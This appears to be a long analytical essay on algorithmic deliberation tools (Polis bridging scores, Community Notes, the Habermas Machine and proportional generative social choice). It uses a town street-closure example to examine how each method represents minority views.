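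The Polis rule favours small groups more than the Remesh rule does, provided Polis has identified them. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. The Remesh score is highest when 60 percent of each group approves. The Polis score is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the small group but only 43 percent of the large one. With Remesh, as with reserved seats on a panel, disabled residents count as a group only if the organiser thinks of them.

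Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, estimates each rater's viewpoint instead of sorting people into groups. Contributors rate proposed notes as helpful or unhelpful, and a model uses past ratings to estimate both the raters' viewpoints and the notes' quality. X shows a note publicly only if raters with meaningfully different viewpoints found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared the periods before and after X introduced this rule. Contributors and notes became less ideologically divided, and the quality of notes stayed the same. The change was gradual, so it may have come from a broader mix of contributors joining over time rather than from the rule changing anyone's behaviour. It is also unclear how much such a rule would help a group like C, whose disagreement with its neighbours has little to do with ideology.

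Choosing opinions by bridging can still leave some participants unrepresented. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested several ways of choosing a short list of opinions, using Remesh discussions about protest that each had up to about 300 American participants. They counted the participants who approved of nothing on the list. The bridging method, which ranked opinions by their lowest approval rate in any political group, left fewer such people than ranking by total approvals, but usually more than rules that guarantee large enough groups a place on the list.

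The most direct evidence on whether people feel represented is a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff describes. In it, a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory method than by the one from Polis.

### Unstable groups and organised voting

Polis recalculates its clusters as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, and its exported data omits the intermediate steps. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exports. Recomputing the number of groups from the final votes gave a different answer in 42 of 112 conversations, and a higher one in 33 of those. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but it seems that group C could gain or lose its veto because of the order in which other people voted.

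Blair and colleagues give a starker example from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve of any number of the 12 candidates. Forty-seven percent of voters, from across the political spectrum, approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Their version of the Polis score ranked him eleventh because of where the boundary between clusters happened to fall. When they deleted votes at random, the Polis ranking became unreliable once more than half were missing, and typical Polis data is missing about 85 percent. But the test is harsher than real use, because deleting 85 percent of the votes on 12 candidates leaves about two per person, while the typical Polis participant casts around 30.

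To avoid relying on one set of groups, they divide people by each of the other statements in turn, into those who approved of it and those who did not. They check how well the statement being scored did on both sides of each split, then average the results. These scores changed much less when votes were missing. With this method, Group C's objection would count to the extent that votes on other statements separate the group from its neighbours.

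The Computational Democracy Project says the consensus score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. By August 2026, Finland's national version, Voxit, and a similar platform, Agora, were computing their groups with a separate program, Red Dwarf, instead of the project's own calculation. The main project has kept its approach, and a preview of its new website still describes using principal component analysis and then forming opinion groups.

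Organised voting is a different threat. Polis was built for easy access and by default recognises participants by a browser cookie, so one person can vote many times by repeatedly deleting the cookie. Multiplying across clusters gives some protection. Suppose the traders' association created 40 fake shopkeepers who all supported statement 3 and opposed statement 2. Statement 3 would lead the plain count by 113 to 62, but with three clusters, statement 2 would still have the higher multiplied score, by 0.116 to 0.090.

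Impersonating the minority would be far more effective. Five fake accounts that supported statement 3, opposed statement 2, and otherwise voted like disabled residents would put statement 3 ahead by 0.233 to 0.222, if Polis placed them in group C. Giving a small group a veto also makes it the easiest group to infiltrate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results while they are still voting, which would help a campaign work out whom to imitate. Organisers can require people to log in, but they will lose some participants by doing so.

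Interaktive Demokratie, a German association that works on online democracy, uses worked examples to argue that clustering methods similar to k-means can reward even honest participants for submitting proposals more extreme than the ones they favour.

### Bland winners and missing reasons

Critics often complain that bridging rewards statements too vague for anyone to oppose. In the Uber consultation, the most widely supported statements included both specific and vague ones. One was that drivers should have liability insurance for their passengers, which is specific enough to put into law. Another was roughly that people should identify the problems, face them, and then solve them.

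Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the complaint. They asked a varied set of raters whether a statement would permit or prohibit particular cases, and scored its ambiguity from 0, if all the raters agreed, to 1, if they were evenly split. For the Uber statements, they used language models to generate 60 cases and 30 raters. Contrary to their expectation, they found no link between ambiguity and broader support in two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

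This result is useful, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The researchers checked their simulated raters against real people in only one policy area, and a clear statement can still be trivial. Agreement is also common on Polis. About 82 percent of the statements in Gelauff's data drew more agreement than disagreement. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which used Polis to gather rules for a chatbot, the average consensus score over 275 statements was 0.64, about the score a statement gets when 80 percent of each of two groups agrees with it. A high score may therefore reflect how easy a statement is to agree with more than any compromise between groups.

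The other complaint is that participants never exchange reasons. Tessler and colleagues write that voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's views, which they consider critical for finding agreement. A shopkeeper can vote against an exemption for disabled drivers without learning why anyone wants it, and people who do want it cannot answer him. The designers left out replies to make it harder for individuals to drag a discussion off topic. Enríquez and colleagues defend such choices, arguing that reply functions encourage flame wars and personal attacks.

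Organisers can add the discussion separately. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in December 2024 vTaiwan followed a Polis vote on regulating AI with a workshop in Taipei. Moderators at the workshop invited people from different opinion groups to explain their positions. The online vote had 104 participants and the workshop had 44, so at least 60 voters were not there to hear the explanations.

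## Writing one statement for the whole group

Unlike Polis, which collects votes without reasons, the Habermas Machine starts by asking participants to write down what they think and why. A language model then drafts one group statement from all their opinions. Google DeepMind named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on reasoned public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

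### From private opinions to a final vote

Participants worked in groups of about five and spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion was 65 words long.

The larger of two language models then read the question and all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, a personalised reward model, read one person's opinion alongside one candidate and scored how much that person was likely to agree. The researchers had trained it on rankings by earlier participants. If it gives two candidates scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 percent.

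The system uses the scores to predict how each person would rank the candidates, then combines these rankings in a simulated election. The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and counts how many people rank each above the other. A candidate that wins all its comparisons wins the election. If the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of wins and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

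The method also handles near-duplicate statements, which a language model easily produces. Suppose three of five people favour an exemption for disabled drivers, but each prefers a different one of the model's three similar wordings. The other two people favour a statement without the exemption. If only first choices counted, that statement would win with two votes, against one for each wording. Under the Schulze method, it loses to each wording by three votes to two.

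The system ran this simulated election several times, and participants then ranked the resulting statements in a real vote, counted by the same method. Each person wrote a private critique of the winner, and the system used the critiques to draft revised statements. Participants ranked the revisions, then chose between the first winner and the top-ranked revision. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

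### Why the counting rule matters

Suppose the woman from group C and four of her neighbours use the system, and it drafts the same two compromises as in the Polis example. Statement X exempts only deliveries, and statement Y exempts disabled drivers too. The table shows the reward model's prediction of how much each person would approve of each statement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Each of the four neighbours | The woman | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
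|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Statement Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

X has the higher average. It also wins a ranked vote, because four of the five people prefer it. A rule based only on the least satisfied person selects Y.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that could use any of these rules except the ranked vote. They all belong to one family of welfare functions, formulas that turn individual approvals u₁ to uₙ into a score for the group:

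W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the plain average (the utilitarian rule). At α = 1, where it needs a separate definition, it gives the geometric mean (the Bernoulli–Nash rule). As α grows without limit, only the lowest approval counts (the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls). In the example, the winner changes from X to Y when α is just under 0.5, so even a moderate concern for inequality is enough to secure the exemption.

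The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues explained in 2026 that averaging relies on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's. Averaging may also reward participants who exaggerate. But a ranked vote ignores strength of feeling, so the woman's inability to reach the pharmacy counts for as much as one neighbour's mild preference for a quieter street.

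In practice, the choice of rule made less difference than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate statements selected under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules, and no rule reliably did best, even on the measure it was designed to maximize. The only statistically significant difference was that the least satisfied person was happier with the utilitarian statements than with the Rawlsian ones, even though the Rawlsian rule is meant to favor that person. The researchers suspect that the utilitarian rule was already selecting statements that dissenters could accept, which left the other rules little to improve.

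There are other possible explanations. A rule can select only from what the model has drafted, so if all 16 candidates resemble X, it cannot select Y. The Rawlsian rule also depends on one person's predicted approval, whereas averaging five predictions partly cancels out their errors.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) addresses the shortage of candidates by applying the worst-off rule while the statement is being written, searching for wording that suits the least satisfied participant. The paper compares this method with the Habermas Machine on the latter's data, but a language model, rather than the participants, estimated how well the statements fit the participants' opinions.

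A user study of group recommendations, *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), found that the counting rule had no overall effect on how fair people found the result, but that its effect depended on the make-up of the group. In groups with a minority, people were more satisfied when a language model chose the rule to suit the group than when the system always used majority rule. The study did not concern politics, but it suggests that the rule's effect may not show up in an experiment where many of the groups mostly agree. In Bakker and colleagues' main evaluation, about half the questions produced no disagreement within the group.

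An organiser who asks a chatbot for a fair compromise lets the chatbot choose the counting rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models 600 cases in which two counting rules led to different winners. When the instructions named no rule, GPT's choices matched one of the two rules in 79 percent of cases, Qwen's in 81 percent and Claude's in 53 percent. When the instructions named a rule, all three models picked the winner under that rule every time. So the organiser should name a rule and tell participants which one it is.

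### What participants thought of the statements

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

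This is a modest win over amateur mediators. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, notes that they came from the same pool as the other participants. A professional mediator might have beaten the system, though the researchers put more weight on its speed, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a control with 245 new people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, one given the critiques and one not. They ranked the statements from the version given the critiques higher. The critiques therefore influenced the text, at least when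 taken together, but the result does not establish that any one person's critique did.

Bakker and colleagues tested individual influence more directly with the earlier system. They secretly left out the opinions of one or two people in a group of five and asked everyone to rate the result. Agreement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale among the people left out than among those included, while both rated the writing about the same. Half a point is a small drop for people whose opinions were left out entirely, probably because someone else in the group had often made a similar point. If so, the drop would be largest for a person whose concern nobody shared.

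Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments also felt they had affected the final outcome "a majority of the time" and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, according to Tessler and colleagues (2026). The outcome was a text, and no policy depended on it. That majority could also consist mostly of people from the larger side of each group.

### Whether groups became less divided

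The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the system. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their groups did not become less divided, so reading other people's views was not enough. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that groups converged similarly after rounds in which the human mediator's statement had won. Having a mediator who drafts a common text may therefore matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

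Participants reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds and a move towards the group in 30 percent.

The system produced similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit, selected them to match the UK population. They met for three one-hour sessions in 2023 but heard no experts. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which opinion moved, which is some reassurance that the AI was not steering participants.

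### How much weight the minority had

Less division is good for a minority only if some of the shift in views comes from the majority. The researchers examined both the statements and the participants' views.

To analyse the group statements, the researchers used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each proposal, they embedded one sentence in favour and one against, and used the line between the two as a scale. They placed every opinion and group statement on that scale, then worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. For example, if the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2, a statement at 0.62 is 30 percent of the way from the majority to the minority, so the minority's weight is 0.30.

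Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the revision took account of the objections. This is the best evidence that the critique round helps minorities, but the gain is small. The revision moved the statement towards the minority by 7 percent of the distance between the two sides.

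The scale is also crude. An opinion's position on it accounted for only 41 percent of the variation in participants' own ratings of the proposal. The scale measures only how far a text is for or against, so "Close the street, with some reservations" and "Close the street, but let disabled drivers in" could get the same score, though only the second would get the woman to the pharmacy. The weight of 0.36 therefore measures how far a statement leans towards the minority, not how much of what the minority said it covers.

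People are better placed to judge coverage. When 155 outsiders compared the AI's statements with those of the human mediators, they found the AI's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly. The comparison had no critique round, so this finding is consistent with the embedding result. But it gives no reason to think that the AI's first drafts cover minority views better than an amateur mediator's do.

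Participants' views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to change sides, the minority would have grown more often, because the majority has more members to lose. People in the minority were therefore probably much more likely to switch.

Participants who moved towards the majority may have heard better arguments, or they may have given way. Tessler and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation, that people moved because they had read so many statements favouring the majority. Groups that saw more of these statements did not move further towards the majority, so repetition alone is an unlikely cause. People may still have given way because they saw a text presented as the group's opinion.

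### Agreement that hides conflict

A group statement usually uses "we", even when some of the group disagree with it. In an example that Bakker and colleagues published from the 2022 system, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, and one of them opposed any interference in the market. The statement began "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices". The rest repeated another participant's opinion almost word for word, including the remark that the help should not be "a handout to the idle". The statement left out the opponent's argument. The researchers warned that someone could present such a text as unanimous and misrepresent the minority.

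The Habermas Machine's critique round lets opponents object, but some may still disagree afterwards. The LessWrong explainer describes a group of five that discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement suggested raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had proposed. Four participants came to oppose fines for not voting, but the fifth still disagreed.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) question how much approval of such statements proves. People may approve of a text because it is vague enough to obscure their disagreement, and they may be more willing to compromise in an experiment than when they have something to lose. The second point seems stronger. The outside raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones, which would be unlikely if the wording were vague, but none of the participants stood to lose something like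 access to a pharmacy.

Critics also object to making agreement the goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design leaves no room for a group to conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández adds that the system is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it.

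Tessler and colleagues replied in 2026 that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People may also accept a statement as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the system highlight disagreement.

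The reply is right about what a language model can write, but the current system selects statements based on endorsement. A draft that records the woman's objection has to compete with drafts that leave it out, and four of the five voters do not share it. They might prefer the honest version, but the 2024 experiments did not test that. An organiser could avoid the problem by publishing the number of people who endorsed the statement, along with the dissenters' critiques, or by publishing several statements instead of one. Either option would also help a council, which may find little to act on in a text that everyone accepts.

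Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, drafting a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the text at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary for the whole group.

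But a small group could lose out at each level. If the town seated its 100 residents at random at ten tables of ten, each table would have an 18 percent chance of having nobody from group C. Most of the other tables would have only one or two members of the group. If three tables included the pharmacy in their statements, it would still be a minority concern among the ten tables, and the final text could omit it even if every step had been proportional.

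### Participants who never meet

In the experiments, participants dealt only with the system. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens". They object that people change their positions because of a calculation of what they will accept, rather than in response to one another's arguments. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, writes in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. Without that, he argues, the system may create only an "illusion of consensus".

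The first objection is slightly overstated, because the statements contain other people's arguments, and participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints. A shopkeeper who reads a statement mentioning the pharmacy learns why someone wants an exemption, which he might never learn on Polis. But he cannot ask the person who wants it about her reasons, and she cannot tell whether he cares.

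Tessler and colleagues accept that trust, empathy and reciprocity may be lost when people write in private, but they argue that people may also be more candid because nobody in the group will judge them. They leave open whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal or for people to accept it in the long run. The experiment does not answer this, because members of the control group could read one another's opinions but not reply, and a conversation might have done better. *Habermolt* (2026) moves further from conversation by having agent representatives deliberate for people.

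### Trusting a choice that nobody can recount

Lazar and Manuali ask why someone in the minority should accept a result produced by a language model, when nobody can recount it like a vote. The model may write something different the next time, and nobody can fully inspect how it produced its text. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related worry in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranks statements.

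Participants rank the finalists themselves, and anyone with their rankings could repeat the count. But participants cannot check how the finalists were chosen. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the woman will accept X, she may never see Y or have the chance to vote for it.

Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who have trouble putting their views into words. When those predictions are wrong, even a perfectly fair counting rule counts the wrong votes. They propose letting participants see and correct their predicted preferences, and having the system ask a question when it is unsure. Either would help the woman more than a technical explanation of the Schulze method.

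Training the reward model for the task also matters. The small model in the Habermas Machine predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task. Both models are now old, so an organiser considering a current chatbot should repeat the comparison and check accuracy for minorities separately.

The system also relies on people writing what they really think. The Schulze method offers some protection against tactical ranking, but it can't stop people from misstating their opinions. A shopkeeper who would accept an exemption for disabled drivers could write that he opposes all exemptions except his own, to try to pull the draft towards X. Tessler and colleagues say that the effects of this are hard to predict, and they call for adversarial testing, in which people try to manipulate the result.

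## Choosing several statements in proportion to support

A single group statement has to cover people who disagree. The town could instead publish a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. The statements can contradict one another, so a disabled resident and a shopkeeper don't have to agree on wording. To decide which positions get a place, *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an idea from elections, that a large enough group is entitled to a statement it likes. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a fixed list of candidates. Here a language model writes the candidate statements, so the slate can include some that no participant thought of.

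### How large a group must be

If n voters elect a committee of k members, each member stands for n/k voters on average, so n/k voters who agree on a candidate have a reasonable claim to a seat. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) turned this reasoning into a condition called justified representation, which works equally well for statements. Let Aᵢ be the set of statements that person i approves of, and let W be a slate of k statements. The slate provides justified representation unless there is a group N* for which all of the following hold:

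- The group is large enough: |N*| ≥ n/k.
- Its members have at least one approved statement in common: ∩Aᵢ ≠ ∅.
- None of them approves of anything on the slate: Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every member i.

This condition is easy to meet. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) showed in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* that when approvals are random, fewer than half of the k places are likely to be enough, and the organiser could fill the rest with anything. In the town, a slate with one statement for the 60 residents who want the street closed and four for the 25 shopkeepers would pass, because each of the residents approves of something on the slate and the condition gives them no further claim.

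Fish and colleagues therefore proposed balanced justified representation, under which each statement can represent only its share of the people. A function ω matches every person i to one statement, ω(i), so that each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down. Each person also has a utility uᵢ(α), which measures how well statement α captures their view. The slate satisfies the condition if, under some such matching, there is no group S of at least n/k people, statement α and level θ such that everyone in S rates α at θ or higher but rates their own matched statement below θ. The lopsided slate now fails because group A's only statement can represent just 20 of its members, and the other 40 are entitled to two more.

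The table shows what the condition guarantees in the town if each group is united behind its own statement and dislikes the others'.

| Statements on the slate (k) | Residents needed | Owed to A (60) | Owed to B (25) | Owed to C (15) | Owed to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 17 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

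Group C has no guarantee until the slate reaches seven statements, when the required group size falls to 100/7, or about 14.3 people. Whoever sets the slate's length therefore also decides which minorities are guaranteed representation, though they may be thinking only about how much a busy councillor will read. Fish and colleagues take the length, k, as given, but suggest that an organiser could produce slates of several lengths and keep the one that fits participants best.

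Including a minority can even be a mistake when the slate is short. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, use a related condition to choose which simulated people a chatbot should consult before it answers a contentious question. In one example, about 80 percent of the simulated people said pension fund managers should be allowed to weigh ethical or political factors. A group needed 25 percent to be guaranteed one of the four places, so the opponents were not entitled to any. Two simpler selection methods picked opponents anyway, and their slates failed the condition because supporters then had less than their share.

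Even with seven statements, group C's guarantee is weak. It applies only if all fifteen members agree, and it requires only that at least one of them gets a good match. If one of the disabled residents also owns a shop and is just as happy with the shopkeepers' statement, matching him to it satisfies the condition for the whole group. The other fourteen are too few to qualify for the guarantee on their own.

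### Two queries to the model

The process that produces the slate uses two kinds of language model query. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is 20, for example, each statement is judged by the lowest rating among the 20 people who like it most, and everyone else's ratings don't affect the choice.

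With 100 people and five statements, the process runs as follows:

1. It requests the statement that would most please its 20 keenest supporters, and adds it to the slate.
2. It predicts everyone's rating of that statement and removes the 20 people who like it most, since they now have a representative.
3. It repeats both steps with the people who are left, until there are five statements and nobody remains.

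Fish and colleagues prove that this process always gives balanced justified representation if the model answers both queries perfectly. In any group of at least n/k people who all rate some statement α at θ or higher, someone must be removed first, because the process eventually removes everyone. At the start of that round, the whole group is still present, so the model could return α, which would score at least θ. The statement it does return must therefore score at least θ too. The person removed is one of that statement's strongest supporters, so they also rate it at θ or higher, which is what balanced justified representation requires for the group.

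As the town example shows, a group without a guarantee may still get a statement. Three statements for A and one for B account for 80 people. The remaining 20, five shopkeepers and all fifteen members of group C, also need a statement. Closing the street with exemptions for deliveries and disabled drivers would probably suit them all. But this result depends on who happened to be left over. With different numbers, C could be sharing its statement with people who want no exemptions.

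### What the proof needs from the model

No real model can search every possible statement for the best one, or predict ratings without error. A more practical limit is how many people's opinions the model can process at once. Fish and colleagues show that with 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if the model never processes more than 16 people's opinions at a time. All 100 people might like one statement, while every set of 16 also has a statement that its members like just as much and nobody else likes. Those 16 people's opinions are not enough to distinguish the popular statement from the other one.

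Real opinions are unlikely to be so awkward. The researchers prove that if opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like religious versus secular, the model can work from random samples of participants with only a small chance of failure. The sample size does not depend on how many people take part, so the method could in principle serve a whole country. In their bound, the sample size grows with roughly the fourth power of the slate's length, so doubling the length multiplies the sample by at least 16.

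In practice, the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings actually differed, it ordered them correctly 87 percent of the time. It was poor at identifying people who might agree with one another, so the researchers found the groups by clustering and used the model only to write statements for them.

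Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, calculated how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the model's statements attract only 80 percent of the supporters that the best possible statement would, with no other errors. A group must then be 1.25 times as large (1/0.8) to be guaranteed protection. On a seven-statement slate, the requirement rises from 15 residents to 19, and group C is guaranteed protection again only with nine statements. The guarantee also loosens by twice the possible prediction error, so if a prediction can be off by one point, the guarantee allows matches up to two points worse.

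Small groups are therefore the first to lose protection when the model is inaccurate. Similarly, Kraiczy and colleagues found in simulations that their method met its condition less often as the slate grew from three places to ten. They suspect this happened because the longer slate had to represent smaller groups, which were more sensitive to prediction errors. An organiser who lengthens the slate to represent minorities needs a better model and readers who are willing to read more statements.

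Fish and colleagues suggest a check that does not rely on the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate. The organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group with an unmet claim. This would show if the model had misread group C, provided a member of the group had written a good statement and enough people had voted on it.

### One hundred opinions in five statements

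In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. The sample matched the population on gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered questions in their own words and rated five example statements, and the process turned their responses into a slate of five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

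Eighty-four people said that the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". These participants' own ratings are evidence of coverage, but not of feeling heard, because they had contributed nothing to the slate. Choosing the matches after seeing the ratings also raised the scores.

The model and the topic may explain much of the success. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 responses and just asked for five statements, 78 people gave their match one of the top two ratings and three rated it below "well". The researchers also checked whether any group was large enough to have a claim to a statement from the rival slate, which required 20 members. The largest group had five members for the proportional slate and nine for the simple one. So the proportional slate was better, but the simple prompt did not clearly fail.

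The two slates differ more in content than in ratings. Three of the five proportional statements make almost the same claim, that abortion should be legal and the decision belongs to the woman. Another opposes abortion in most cases, and the last takes a middle position. This fits the original sample, where about 60 people preferred one of two pro-choice examples, 17 preferred restricting abortion to certain circumstances and 15 preferred a ban. Neither of the smaller groups had the 20 people needed to guarantee it a statement on its own, but each still got one, as group C might.

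About eight people preferred to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but no statement on the proportional slate clearly represents them. The simple prompt's slate did include a time limit, as well as a ban without exceptions. A legislator would learn more about the range of views from that slate, and more about how common each view was from the proportional one.

Hafid and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of repetition with a rule that keeps the balanced matching but avoids near-duplicates where it can. In the Remesh discussions about protest, this rule usually left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of when the list had only two or three places. On longer lists, a rule that simply spread its choices across the range of opinion could do better than the standard proportional rules. Proportional guarantees seem to help most on the shortest lists,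 although those are also where they exclude the largest minorities.

### Sharing out the words

Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Each participant controls an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement. In a conference presentation, they said that x percent of users should control about x percent of the words.

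With a 100-word limit, each of the town's residents controls one word. The woman's comment about the pharmacy is 16 words long, one more than group C controls. With a 200-word limit, each resident would control two words, so any eight could include the comment. A word limit removes the sharp cut-off between groups that get a statement and groups that do not, since a small group can always choose a shorter one. But the organiser still decides how much a minority can say by setting the limit.

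Boehmer and colleagues use an example to argue that each opinion should get space in proportion to its support. Nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, and a slate gives each side one statement of the same length. Everyone approves of one of the statements, so the slate passes the weaker version of justified representation, which does not require balanced matching. But they consider the slate highly misleading because the two opinions get equal space. Under their balanced condition, statements for the majority's opinion would take up nine-tenths of the words.

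Giving each side equal space can create false balance. A councillor who sees one paragraph for closing the street and one against it could easily conclude that the town is evenly split. The councillor could learn the actual split more clearly from a note beside each statement giving the number of residents it represents than from the length of the statements. The words saved could go to explaining the less familiar positions. Most people already know why someone might want a street without cars, but the problem with the pharmacy takes a sentence or two to explain. The better argument for proportional space is that a large group may have more to say, since 60 people who want the street closed may have different reasons.

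The slates produced by the researchers' system, PROSE, only partly support this. PROSE summarised three sets of 80 patient reviews of medicines and the comments of 41 participants in the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. It often used the majority's words to repeat a point. One slate about a contraceptive pill includes both "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and "This pill works well after initial side effects subside." The smallest groups had very few words. On the slate about a weight-loss drug, where each reviewer controlled two words, "Disappointed hope" is the last statement.

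PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets, between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the four alternatives scored between 2.5 and 3.3. The scores came from GPT-4o, prompted differently from the version that built the slates, and no reviewers or residents rated the slates. On the weight-loss reviews, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any of them scored 3.15 against PROSE's 3.39, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also tested each PROSE slate against 100 other system-generated statements. Between 5 and 19 percent of these revealed a group with an unmet claim. That was fewer than for any alternative on the same data, but too many to call the guarantee secure in practice.

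### What a fair share leaves open

Proportionality depends on how many people hold a view, not on how much they stand to lose. PROSE's two slates from reviews of the contraceptive pill include "severe side effects", mood, skin and weight, but not blood clots or seizures. A version of the system with five statements and no word limit produced longer slates from the same reviews. These include both risks, and one includes fatal clots. The extra length may explain the difference. Still, someone deciding whether to take the pill would want to know about a rare and deadly risk before reading a fourth remark about mood swings. The woman's problem with the pharmacy also affects few people severely.

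An organiser could reserve a place for any objection that describes serious harm, however few participants support it. Somebody would then have to judge which harms are serious, and choosing statements in proportion to support was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

Proportional rules also give harmful views the same claim to a place as any others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes this kind of inclusion as based on "representing people, not ideas". If fifteen residents wanted disabled people kept out of the town centre, they would be entitled to a place on a seven-statement slate on the same terms as group C. Fish and colleagues limit the possible statements to those that are well-formed and on topic, and an organiser could also exclude abuse. The guarantee would then cover only the views the organiser permits, so participants should know the exclusion rule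 before they write.

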